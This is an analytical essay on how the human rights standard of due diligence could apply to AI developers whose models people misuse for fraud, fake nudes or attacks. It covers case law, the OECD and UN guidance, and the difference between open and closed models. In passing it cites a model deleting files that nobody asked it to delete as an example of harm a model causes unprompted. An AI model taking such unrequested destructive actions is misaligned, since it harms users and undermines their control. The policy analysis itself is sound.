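# Due diligence duties of AI developers to prevent misuse of their models

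## The due diligence standard in human rights law

Due diligence is a standard of conduct that requires reasonable care against a risk that one knew of or should have known of. In human rights law, it matters most when a private person does the harm and the victim, or the victim's family, blames the state. Human rights treaties bind governments, but courts have also held states responsible for killings and other abuses by people who did not work for them, because the authorities failed to take reasonable steps.

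Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models resemble states in one respect. They rarely commit the fraud or harassment that people use their models for, but they built the models, chose how to release them and may have had warning of the misuse. Whether due diligence could define what these companies owe the public depends on what the standard requires of states and on how a model gets from the company to the person who misuses it.

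*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which pilots a method for testing language models against human rights norms, notes that states remain the main bearers of formal duties in human rights law. Under United Nations principles, businesses are also expected to respect rights. Lawyers divide a state's duties into negative ones, such as not killing or torturing, and positive ones, such as due diligence, which require the state to act.

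### A disappearance in Honduras

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988) concerned the disappearance of a university student, Manfredo Velásquez. On 12 September 1981, several heavily armed men in civilian clothes, driving a car without licence plates, seized him in a car park in Tegucigalpa. Three petitions for habeas corpus, which ask a judge to examine whether a detention is lawful, and two criminal complaints led nowhere. He was still missing when the court gave judgment nearly seven years later. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, many of them similarly taken in daylight by disguised men in cars with tinted windows and false plates. It was common knowledge in the country that soldiers, police or people under their orders were responsible, but officials denied it.

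Secrecy of this kind makes proof difficult. If a state were responsible only for acts traced to a particular official, it could escape responsibility by sending its agents out in plain clothes. The court addressed this problem through Article 1(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights, in which states undertake to "respect" rights and to "ensure" them. The court reasoned that ensuring rights means organising the whole apparatus of government so that people can enjoy them, which includes preventing, investigating and punishing violations. It held in paragraph 172 that an illegal act by a private or unidentified person can make the state responsible for its own "lack of due diligence" in preventing the act or responding to it.

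The court held that the state must take reasonable preventive steps, which may be legal, political, administrative or cultural. It declined to list them because they vary with the law and conditions of each country. A violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to take preventive measures. But a state that exposes a person to forces that torture and kill with impunity breaches its duty even if that person comes to no harm. After a violation, the authorities must investigate seriously, and a state that lets private groups act with impunity is also in breach.

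The judges did not strictly need this reasoning to decide the case, because they concluded that state agents had taken Velásquez. They added that Honduras would have been responsible even without that finding, since its institutions had clearly failed to act. The judgment therefore states the rule plainly, but it is a poor example of a wrong committed only by private actors. A case from London is a more useful example.

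### A shooting in London

The killer in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) was a schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis. In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School noticed that Paget-Lewis had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. By March 1987 Paget-Lewis had photographed Ahmet, given him money, followed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green home and spread sexual rumours about Leslie. The headmaster met a police officer four times that month. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and their files disappeared from its office. In April Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. A psychiatrist who worked for the education authority examined him three times and saw personality problems but no mental illness. The authority suspended him in June, reprimanded him in August and let him teach at other schools.

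Meanwhile, somebody threw a brick through a window of the Osmans' home, jammed the front door lock with glue, and repeatedly damaged the car's windows and tyres. The family told the police. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van in which Leslie Green was a passenger, and the van's driver reported that Paget-Lewis had said he would be "doing life" in a few months. A week later Paget-Lewis told education officials that he blamed the deputy head for his troubles. He said he would not do a "Hungerford" in a school, referring to a massacre of sixteen people that year, but would see the man at home. On 17 December officers went to arrest him for criminal damage but did not find him. They put his name on the national police computer and took no other active steps to trace him.

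In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, and wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the deputy head's house, where he wounded the deputy head and killed his son. He asked the officers who arrested him why they had not stopped him, since he had given them all the warning signs.

The English courts dismissed the family's negligence claim without a trial because public policy protected the police from such suits. The family then relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to life. The British government accepted that the police may have to protect one individual from another, but argued that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard of that duty could breach the Convention. The judges rejected this as too rigid. Under the test in paragraph 116 of their judgment, a state is in breach if its authorities "knew or ought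 to have known at the time" of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people from someone else's crime, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avert it. The judges limited the duty so that it would not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, since human conduct is unpredictable and police resources are finite, and because officers must also respect the rights of suspects.

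The family lost under Article 2 by seventeen votes to three. The police knew of the fixation of the teacher, Paget-Lewis, but nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger. No evidence tied Paget-Lewis to the vandalism, which had not threatened anyone's life. A psychiatrist had seen no sign of violence in him, so the police could hardly have been expected to see one. His threats were cryptic and seemed to be aimed at the deputy head or Leslie Green. The family listed missed opportunities, such as searching his home or detaining him under mental health law, but the judges doubted that these steps would have stopped him and would not blame officers for taking the presumption of innocence seriously.

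The case was closer than the court's vote suggests, since the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the complaint first, had rejected the Article 2 claim by only ten votes to seven. The judges took the warnings largely one at a time and found each too weak, but a reader who treats them as a single escalating series may well disagree. The court did find that the English courts had violated the family's right of access to a court by treating police immunity as a complete defence without weighing the merits, and it awarded the mother and son £10,000 each.

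### Conduct and result

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches through poor effort and not through a bad outcome alone. Ali Osman's death therefore did not in itself prove that the police had failed. *Mapping out due diligence in regional human rights law* (Malaihollo and Lane, 2024) uses a doctor as the classic example, since she must take sufficient care of each patient but need not heal every one. Under an obligation of result, only the outcome counts. If a state must make some act a crime, it breaches that duty by not passing the law, however hard it tried. Some of a state's duties to protect people are of this stricter kind.

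An obligation of conduct also lets whoever bears it choose the methods. Malaihollo and Lane see this as a technique of regulation in which the treaty sets the aim and each state, which knows its own conditions best, works out the measures. The weakness is that this depends heavily on good faith, without which a state could take token measures and present them as a real effort.

Due diligence can still be a strict standard. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, discussed this under environmental law in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are inherently heavier, and that some duties have features of both. A state under an obligation of conduct must use all the means reasonably available to it. The court called the standard "stringent" for climate harm because the scientific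 evidence of the risk is beyond dispute.

The effort required of states includes finding out about risks. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of case law by the court's registry, judges now examine whether the authorities assessed the risk adequately and whether they responded adequately to any risk they found or should have found. They judge both by what the authorities could have known at the time, without hindsight. Bulgaria failed this test in *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), in which a man harassed his estranged wife for nine months and then killed her. The authorities responded promptly to only one of her complaints, never assessed the danger thoroughly, and issued protective orders that had no practical effect. The court found that a proper assessment would have revealed a real and immediate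 risk to her life. The Bulgarian authorities had her complaints but did not consider them together, whereas in *Osman* the judges thought that the police had no decisive warning to act on.

The test also covers victims whom the authorities could not have identified in advance. The same guide describes *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), in which the police had not taken a gun from a student whose internet posts contained no specific threat but cast doubt on his fitness to own one. He later killed people at his school. The court held that, because firearms are inherently dangerous, the state had to set up and rigorously apply a system of safeguards against their misuse.

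### What raises or lowers the standard

The effort required varies from case to case. Malaihollo and Lane draw four parameters from the judgments of the European and Inter-American courts: knowledge or foreseeability, the interests at stake, the state's capacity, and its level of control.

Knowledge usually triggers the duty. Courts have found evidence of actual knowledge in legislation addressing the danger, scientific research, official reports and a history of similar harm. Constructive knowledge, meaning what the authorities should have known had they taken reasonable care to find out, is also enough. In the *Pueblo Bello Massacre* case (2006), paramilitaries in Colombia had forcibly disappeared 37 people and executed six others. Nobody proved that officials specifically knew of the attack beforehand, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state's duty to protect did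 not depend on such knowledge. However, a state that knew of a danger only in the abstract is not automatically in breach when the harm occurs.

How demanding the duty is depends on the interests at stake. A state must do more, and has less freedom in choosing how, when the threatened right is weighty or the likely victim is vulnerable, such as a child. The European court has required states to do everything within their power to protect life, but only what is reasonable in the circumstances to protect possessions. Competing interests, such as the liberty and privacy of suspects, also count, but in domestic violence cases the court has refused to let a perpetrator's rights override the victim's right to life.

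Due diligence requires a state to do only what its money and legal powers allow. Even a poor state, however, must set up a basic framework of law and institutions. Beyond that minimum, the European Court of Human Rights decides case by case and has given little guidance on how to measure a state's capacity.

The last parameter is the state's control over the source of the harm. (Control over the victim is a separate matter, which helps determine whether the state owes that person any human rights duty at all.) The more a state supports or tolerates the people who cause the harm, the more it must do to stop them, even if it does not command them. A state that has helped create the danger has special obligations to prevent the harm. In the *Ituango Massacres* case (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that Colombia had such obligations, although the country already had a legal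 framework against such crimes.

No formula combines the four factors. Judges ask what was reasonable under each one, then use reasonableness again to weigh them against one another. If a threat to someone's life was hard to foresee, for example, the low foreseeability favours the state, but the importance of the interest counts against it. Malaihollo and Lane think that a state that did nothing in such a case would probably be in breach. This flexibility allows one standard to cover both a detective's response to a threat and the regulation of a polluting steel plant. It also means that a duty-bearer may not know whether it did enough until a court rules.

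The scheme has two limits that matter to anyone adopting it. Malaihollo and Lane took their cases from earlier scholarship, and many concern the right to life, so the parameters may fit grave threats better than lesser ones. Malaihollo and Lane also set causation aside, so the parameters indicate how much care a state owed, but not whether that care would have prevented the harm.

### How a model reaches its users

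A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. Training uses vast amounts of text, images or other data to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts such data well. The developer then usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The result is a large computer file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

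The developer of a closed model does not release the file that contains the model. Users send requests through an app or a website to computers run by the developer or its partners, and receive only the answers. The models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT work this way. Users often reach a model through another business. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot for its customers can link its own software to the developer's service through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange requests and answers. The bank is then a deployer, meaning that it puts the model to use in a product or service. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is both developer and deployer. Since each request has to pass through the service, whoever runs the service can refuse the request or close the account behind it.

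An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. People can download, copy and alter the weights, and run them on their own machines. They can use the model without sending requests to the developer's computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An open-weight model is not necessarily "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

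Fine-tuning is a common way to alter a model. It continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples so that the weights shift towards a new task or style. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical letters so that it drafts them in the right form. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that led a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters another organisation's model is a downstream modifier. Anyone with the skill and hardware can do this to a model with open weights. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which they run on their own machines and under terms they set.

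A person misuses a model when they use it to harm others or break the law. A fraudster clones a woman's voice from a short recording and phones her parents to ask for money. A teenager uses an image model to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude and shares it. An intruder uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code that exploits it. A man planning an attack on a crowd asks a chatbot to help him prepare. In each case the harmful purpose is a person's, which distinguishes misuse from harm that a model causes unprompted, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to delete.

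A user's purpose is not always clear from the request. A security engineer hired to test a company's software might type the same words as an intruder. Several parties may also be involved in a single misuse. For example, a fake nude may come from an open-weight model that one person fine-tuned for pornography and another made available through a website, so the developer, the modifier, the deployer and the teenager who used the site all contributed to it.

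## How a duty of states could reach companies

Human rights treaties bind states, so someone whose voice a fraudster cloned with an AI model cannot sue the model's developer in the European Court of Human Rights. The due diligence standard could still reach the developer in three ways. A state may owe people a duty to regulate AI companies, international organisations may ask companies to exercise due diligence voluntarily, or a court or legislature may adopt the standard and apply it to companies.

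### Regulation by the state

The reasoning that required Finland to have safeguards against the misuse of guns could also oblige a state to regulate AI models.

In June 2026 the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) published a report on the due diligence that states owe in relation to AI. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the High Commissioner treats this as an old standard applied to a new subject. The report traces the standard to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, about fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, and the *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters. It also relies on a 2025 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called for "enhanced due diligence" on climate change, including independent monitoring and risk assessment based on the best available science.

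The High Commissioner says that due diligence is harder for AI because it is opaque, operates at scale, needs a lot of data, and has supply chains that cross many borders. In the High Commissioner's view, these features increase the responsibility of states. States cannot plead ignorance of many of the risks, because researchers have already documented them and states therefore "know or ought to know" of them. The European court used the same words in *Osman*.

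According to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. In higher-risk contexts, supervisors should be able to investigate and demand independent audits. The High Commissioner recommends a "smart mix" of regulation and incentives. García Salamanca lists the European Union's supply-chain directive among the models that the report cites.

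The report is less helpful on misuse by private people. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, lists four high-risk areas: law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications. Governments themselves use AI in all four. García Salamanca points out that the report proposes no binding way to enforce these duties against a state that lacks the will or skill to carry them out.

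Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life obliges states to regulate the development of AI. They are concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but they say that experts generally agree the risk is above zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, so states must regulate AI despite the uncertainty. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.

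Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on a principle of precaution in place of a clear warning, because an extinction risk of unknown probability would not easily count as real and immediate under the *Osman* test. The same reasoning might extend to a person who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, where waiting for proof could be disastrous. Precaution adds little for voice-cloning fraud, which is a familiar crime.

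Even if these arguments succeed, the duty falls on the state. A developer's obligations would come from whatever law the state passed, and would vary between countries. If the state passed no law, a victim's human rights claim would be against the state for failing to act, and the state's duty would create no obligation for the developer. A developer might also work in one country while its model harms people in another. The High Commissioner calls such problems "jurisdictional gaps", since no single state oversees the whole system.

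### Voluntary standards for companies

The United Nations has addressed companies directly since 2011, when its Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The 31 principles set out the duty of states to protect people from abuses by business, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and ways for victims to obtain a remedy.

The UN Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations. Ruggie and Sherman (2017) write in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* that companies' responsibility to respect human rights rests on a social norm, and that it applies regardless of what local law requires or whether the state meets its own human rights obligations. To meet this responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing its effects on human rights, acting on the findings,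 tracking the results and telling people what it has done.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adapted this process to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the European Union support the guidance, according to Abelson and Bijelic's *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026). The guidance is voluntary for companies, but governments have committed to promoting the wider guidelines behind it. They also maintain National Contact Points, offices that consider complaints that a company has not followed those guidelines.

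The OECD guidance covers suppliers of data, money and hardware, companies that build or operate AI systems, and businesses that use them. The second group includes model developers and companies that deploy a system through any channel, and the OECD expressly includes the distribution of open-source software. The expectations therefore still apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights, and they may also apply to a downstream modifier that releases its own version.

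The process has six steps, which a company carries out continuously and often at the same time. The example here is an imaginary developer that sells API access to an image model and worries that people will use the model to make fake nudes.

1. **Policies and management.** The developer makes its board and senior managers responsible for due diligence and sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk. It creates a system for monitoring incidents and a channel through which staff can raise concerns. It also tells customers and resellers what it expects of them.

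2. **Finding and ranking risks.** The developer considers the intended uses of its model and any "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". It consults incident databases, court cases and people whom the model might harm. It then ranks each risk by likelihood and severity, where severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Fake nudes should rank high, because the OECD gives explicit images made for harassment and blackmail as an example of grave harm, and numerous reports of similar systems being misused as a sign that harm is likely. With thousands of customers, the developer cannot investigate everyone equally. It can flag risky sales, such as one to a website that offers to "undress" photographs, and look into them before approving them.

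3. **Preventing and reducing harm.** The developer has testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and may release it in stages. The examples of measures against misuse include turning away risky users, limiting how many outputs a user can generate, filtering outputs, banning certain uses and suspending the system. If severe harm is imminent or under way, the developer should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

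4. **Tracking results.** The developer checks whether its filters work, looks for risks that it missed, and periodically reviews whether customers have made the changes they promised.

5. **Communicating.** It publishes the significant risks it found, what it did about them and how it tested the model. Where relevant, it also reports attempts to get round its safeguards. It may withhold information for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality.

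6. **Remedy.** If the developer caused or contributed to the harm, it helps to put things right. For the victim of a fake nude, this might mean getting the image taken down, compensation, psychological care or an apology.

The OECD also expects a company to use leverage, meaning its influence over the businesses it deals with. Before a sale, the developer can write conditions into the contract. Afterwards, it can threaten to withhold updates, technical support or the servers the customer's product depends on. This threat is powerful against an API customer but nearly useless against someone running a downloaded copy. According to the guidance, licence terms may also be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

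The OECD warns against treating these example measures as an exhaustive checklist. What a company should do depends on its size, its part in the harm and how severe the harm is. The guidance describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", so a company need not solve every problem at once. But it should be able to show that it has a credible way of choosing priorities and is making progress against targets with deadlines.

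OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD on business conduct, called the guidance useful but disappointing. It had wanted a list, with examples, of AI's many harms to people and the environment. It also objected that the guidance does not name governments as users of AI and, under repressive regimes, as potential "mis-users", and that it only hints at the gaps in other AI standards, particularly on consulting affected people and providing remedies. Trade unions made a similar complaint about the missing list of harms, as Petterson reports in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD defends its "risk-agnostic" approach as a way to keep the guidance current.

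The criticism is partly fair. The guidance lists high-risk uses, from weapons development to criminal sentencing. Under it, companies should also avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. But the list does not mention fraud, and the guidance does not specify how often a filter may fail before it becomes inadequate. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide which misuse matters and how much prevention is enough.

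### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

Under both the UN and OECD standards, what a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The table gives a hypothetical case of misuse for each kind of involvement.

| Involvement | Meaning | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | A developer's managers use its voice model to impersonate and discredit a journalist | Stop, prevent a repetition and repair the harm |
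| Contributing | The company produces the harm together with others, or substantially facilitates or encourages another party's harmful act | A developer supplies an unfiltered image model to a website that advertises fake nudes | Stop contributing, use leverage over the website and help to repair the harm |
| Directly linked | The harm is connected to the company's product through a business relationship, but the company did not contribute | An advertising agency with a clean record gets round a developer's filters and fakes an actor's endorsement | Use leverage over the agency; the developer may help with repair but need not provide it |

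A developer will seldom be the sole cause of misuse unless its own people misuse the model. Closed models are a harder case, because the developer's computers produce the harmful output, such as a fake nude. The OECD says that a company causes harm when its model leaks private data that the company trained it on. With a fake nude, however, the user chose the victim and asked for the picture, so it seems better to say that the developer contributed to the harm than that it caused it.

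The line between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it matters most to developers, because only a company that contributed has to help repair the harm. The OECD illustrates the line with a company that sells worker-monitoring software that flags behaviour such as frequent negative remarks about the employer. One customer, reportedly fined for unlawful union busting, uses the software to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss. The seller contributed to this harm because the intended use was likely to be harmful, the product lacked sufficient safeguards and the customer's record was a warning sign. In a variation, a university obtains the same software for a study of productivity but also secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The seller did not substantially facilitate that harm, because the stated purpose was unlikely to cause any and nothing suggested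 that the university was a risky customer.

If a developer learns that the advertising agency is faking endorsements but does nothing about it and keeps serving the agency, the developer may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it.

Open-weight models fit this scheme less well. The commentary to the Guiding Principles defines business relationships broadly to include partners, organisations in a company's value chain and others directly linked to its products. The term may not cover an anonymous individual who downloads a free model. Even if it does, the developer has almost no leverage over that person and can act only before release.

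### A process and a standard of conduct

Lawyers and business people use "due diligence" to mean different things. In law, it is a standard of conduct that protects people whom carelessness might hurt. *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* (Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, *European Journal of International Law*, 2017) traces this meaning to ancient Rome, where the law compared a person's conduct with that of a *diligens paterfamilias*, roughly a prudent head of a household, whatever the person had intended. In business, due diligence usually means an investigation in which, for example, a buyer examines a company's contracts, finances and legal risks to protect itself before the purchase.

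Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the Guiding Principles mix the two meanings of due diligence without explaining how they fit together. Principle 17 describes due diligence as a process. But when Ruggie introduced the principles, he wrote that companies should "act with due diligence to avoid infringing the rights of others", which sounds like a standard of conduct. Under Principle 11, which uses neither meaning, companies should simply avoid infringing human rights and address the harms they are involved in.

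They see two dangers in this. The first is that a company might believe it has done enough once it has carried out the process. Their example is a 2012 guide from IPIECA, an oil and gas industry association, which presented human rights due diligence as good practice and left out the responsibility to provide a remedy. The second is that it is unclear whether a company that took every reasonable care, and harmed people anyway, has to repair the harm.

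Bonnitcha and McCorquodale base their solution on the law on states. A state is responsible for its own violations however careful it was, but for violations by private people only if it failed to exercise due diligence. They would likewise hold a company strictly responsible for its own harms, and apply a due diligence standard to harms caused by those it does business with. They find support in Principle 13, under which a company should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm but only "seek to prevent" harm to which it is directly linked. They also argue that the company usually holds the evidence of how careful it was. After a disaster like the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, they say, victims should not have to prove poor maintenance before the company owes them a remedy.

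Ruggie and his former legal adviser, John Sherman, replied in the same issue that there was no confusion. They argued that the history of the legal standard is irrelevant, because the Guiding Principles define human rights due diligence in their own way, as a search for risks to people throughout the life of a project, and because the corporate responsibility rests on a social norm. They conceded that Ruggie's wording in one earlier report "may have been infelicitous". Ruggie and Sherman also objected that there are three kinds of involvement, not two. In their view, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to repair it even if the company had good policies and did not foresee the harm. Under their opponents' rule, they wrote, a company that had carried out due diligence but failed to foresee the harm would owe no remedy.

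This last objection seems to misread the proposal. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale treat contributing to harm as part of a company's own conduct, for which they want strict responsibility, so both sides would require a company that contributed to harm to help repair it, even if it had been careful. They disagree about where that rule comes from. Ruggie is the better authority on what he intended, but his critics have a point about the text, because readers cannot always tell which meaning of "due diligence" applies.

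On either view, a standard of conduct is hard to avoid for AI misuse. The user commits the harmful act, so someone must decide whether the developer contributed to it before considering a remedy. In the workplace monitoring example, the answer depended on what the seller could foresee and what safeguards it had built, which are questions about how careful the seller was.

A developer can therefore complete the process and still fall below the standard. Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning model. It adopts a policy, identifies fraud as a serious risk, adds a filter, tests it, publishes the results and opens a complaints desk. The tests show that the filter misses most attempts to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. The company could stop many of these attempts at little cost by asking the speaker to read out a random sentence, but it puts this off until next year's version. It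 has done something under each of the six steps and has a plan for improvement. A court applying a standard of conduct would probably still conclude that a reasonable company with those test results would not have waited.

Whether the company properly completed the third step, preventing harm, depends on how much prevention was reasonable and how soon, and the due diligence process does not specify either. The commentary to Principle 17 warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically and fully protect them from liability. Conversely, a small developer with hardly any paperwork can meet the standard for that risk by adding the consent check on the first day.

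### Borrowing the standard

A legislature or court that wanted to apply due diligence to developers would have to choose between the two meanings. Laws on other subjects show why the choice matters. The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing about slavery in their operations and supply chains. As Bonnitcha and McCorquodale point out, the Act does not make a company liable for slavery in its supply chain. A similar law for AI would require a developer to report on its safeguards, however weak they were.

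Other laws make liability depend on the quality of the effort. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The United States Securities Act of 1933 makes a company's directors liable for false statements in the documents for a sale of shares, unless they prove that they carried out a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. This defence combines a process, the investigation, with a standard of conduct, the reasonableness of their belief. A similar law on AI could make a developer liable when its customers commit fraud with its model, unless it proved that its safeguards were adequate.

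Courts could borrow the standard without new legislation. In many countries, people can sue for negligence, a failure to take the care the law expects. The Roman idea of the prudent householder influenced this area of law too, including the English test of what a reasonable person would have done. A judge hearing a fraud victim's claim against a developer could therefore use human rights cases as a guide to what the developer should have known and done.

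No treaty would oblige a judge to apply the human rights test for states to companies, and there are reasons to reject the comparison between the two. A judge who accepted the comparison would still have to decide how much of the test to adopt. For example, the *Osman* threshold of a real and immediate risk to life would exclude most fraud and fake nudes.

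## Foreseeability: which misuse a developer should anticipate

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position, with the information available at the time, would have anticipated that kind of harm. For a developer, foreseeable misuse is the kind that a competent AI company would expect before it releases a model or while it runs one as a service.

Foreseeability is different from probability. A theatre owner can foresee a fire, although most theatres never burn down. But workers who breathed asbestos dust were already likely to fall ill at a time when doctors didn't have the evidence to predict it.

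Foreseeability differs from knowledge, which concerns the facts the developer had or should have found out. A developer can foresee that fraudsters will try its voice-cloning model without knowing of any among its customers. A familiar danger can likewise be foreseeable when nobody knows whom it will harm. Courts often combine the two concepts in the phrase "knew or ought to have known", and Malaihollo and Lane treat them as one parameter.

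### The murders in Ciudad Juárez

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered such a danger in *González et al. ("Cotton Field") v. Mexico* (2009). Murders of women had been a problem in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, since 1993. In 1998 the national human rights commission warned publicly that the number would probably rise unless the authorities acted immediately. The state created a special prosecutor's office, but most of its heads stayed only a few months. By 2005 courts had ruled on only four of 92 documented sexual crimes.

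Claudia Ivette González, 20, Laura Berenice Ramos, 17, and Esmeralda Herrera, 15, disappeared in the autumn of 2001. According to a case summary by Rodriguez, González arrived two minutes late for work and could not get in, and nobody saw her alive after that day. LSE's *Gonzalez, Monreal and Monarrez v Mexico* recounts that when the families went to the authorities, officials replied that the women were "probably with their boyfriends". On 6 November their bodies were found in a cotton field, along with those of five other murdered women.

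Nobody proved who the killers were or that officials had taken part, so the judges had to decide whether Mexico should have prevented the deaths. They considered the periods before and after the women disappeared separately. Before the disappearances, Mexico knew that women in the city were in danger, particularly young women from poor families. But the evidence did not show that it knew of a "real and imminent danger" to these three, and the judges held that failing to prevent the disappearances did not in itself make the state responsible.

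Once the authorities received the reports, they knew from what was happening in the city that three particular women faced a real and imminent risk of sexual abuse and death. The judges held that Mexico then owed "strict due diligence", including an exhaustive search in the first hours and days. Officials took statements and completed formalities instead, so Mexico was in breach.

The judges said that Mexico had failed to comply "in general" with the duty of prevention because it lacked a general policy, which it could have started in 1998 at the latest. They did not explain what would follow from that failure alone, because Mexico was in breach anyway. They later decided another case in the same way. According to a judge's separate opinion published by CEJIL, a human rights organisation, the state in that case knew of rising violence against women and girls but not of a real and immediate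 risk to the particular victim.

A developer that has read about voice-cloning fraud knows of a general risk, roughly as Mexico did before the disappearances. If a woman then complains that a named customer has cloned her voice and is phoning her parents for money, the developer has been told of a specific threat to specific people, as Mexico was when the families made their reports.

### What counts as real and immediate

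The European Court of Human Rights uses almost the same words, "real and immediate risk", in its *Osman* test, but has never fully explained them. Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, suggests that "real" can refer to how likely the harm is and "immediate" to how soon it may come. The Court's judgments differ widely on how soon that must be.

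In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), people lived beside a municipal rubbish tip that gave off methane. A report dated 7 May 1991 highlighted the risk of an explosion, and the tip exploded on 28 April 1993. The court considered the danger immediate throughout those two years, since the site kept operating in the same conditions. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), a psychiatric patient killed himself 26 days after an earlier attempt. The court found no immediate risk, because he had shown no worrying signs in the days before his death. Two dissenting judges thought the earlier attempt should have been enough warning.

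The two results are easier to reconcile if immediacy depends on the source of the danger. Methane in a tip keeps building up unless somebody intervenes, while a patient's state of mind can change within a week. A model is more like the tip, since whatever it enables people to do today it will still enable next year if nobody changes it. A user is more like the patient, since a violent message from last winter is weak evidence of what its writer intends now.

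The European court has also refused to treat a pattern of violence as a warning about each possible victim. In *Sakine Epözdemir and Others v. Turkey* (2015), somebody murdered a lawyer for a pro-Kurdish party during a wave of unsolved killings. The court found no violation of the right to life because the authorities did not know that this lawyer was at risk. Two judges dissented, arguing that the authorities should have concluded that everyone in the targeted group was at risk. In other cases, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque proposed requiring only a "present" risk when a state knows that part of its population suffers repeated violence.

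Stoyanova sees good reasons to keep a demanding threshold. Protecting one person often means restricting another, and a state that intervened on weak evidence would intrude on many people's lives. A developer would intrude in the same way if it read private conversations, closed accounts or reported users to the police on weak evidence. But a demanding threshold for action against individuals is acceptable only if some other duty covers dangers to the public at large.

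### Releasing a model and flagging a user

European human rights law requires states to protect particular people from a real and immediate risk, and also to maintain laws and administrative systems that protect society in general. Stoyanova explains that this general duty applies all the time. The victim need not be identifiable in advance, and the European Court of Human Rights has not required the risk to be immediate, but the state is responsible only if it knew or should have known of a general problem.

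*Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002) shows how the two duties work together. Prisoners serving sentences for violent crimes killed a passer-by while on leave from prison. The authorities could not have known that this man would be attacked, so they had no duty to protect him personally. The judges then asked whether the system of prison leave protected the public well enough and decided that it did, partly because statistics showed that prisoners under such arrangements committed very few crimes.

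The general duty fits a model release better. Stoyanova cites a distinction between risks that are "centrally and mass produced" and risks that come in separate units, and suggests that the general duty deals with the first type. A model release clearly belongs to that type, because one company's decision exposes the public to everything users will do with the model, and nobody can identify the victims beforehand. If the developer had to act only for identifiable victims, it would owe nothing to anyone on the day of release. At that point, it should have a duty to adopt rules and safeguards suited to the kinds of misuse it can foresee.

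When a company flags a single user, it has a duty to respond to that person specifically. Suppose a reviewer sees that a man has spent the evening asking a chatbot how to get into his former wife's flat and how long the police take to arrive. General rules against violence are no longer enough, and the company has to decide quickly what to do about this man.

The European test fits developers imperfectly because it depends on whether the authorities could identify the victim, while a developer can more often identify the user. Someone planning to attack a crowd may have logged in with his own name and credit card before choosing a place. The person-specific duty would work better for developers if an identified user who poses a real and immediate risk were enough to trigger it, even if the developer could not name the victim.

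Developers should also be careful with the reasoning in *Mastromatteo*. A very low rate of crime among a limited number of prisoners means few victims, but if a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 seriously misuses it, that is 5,000 people.

### When the harm would be grave

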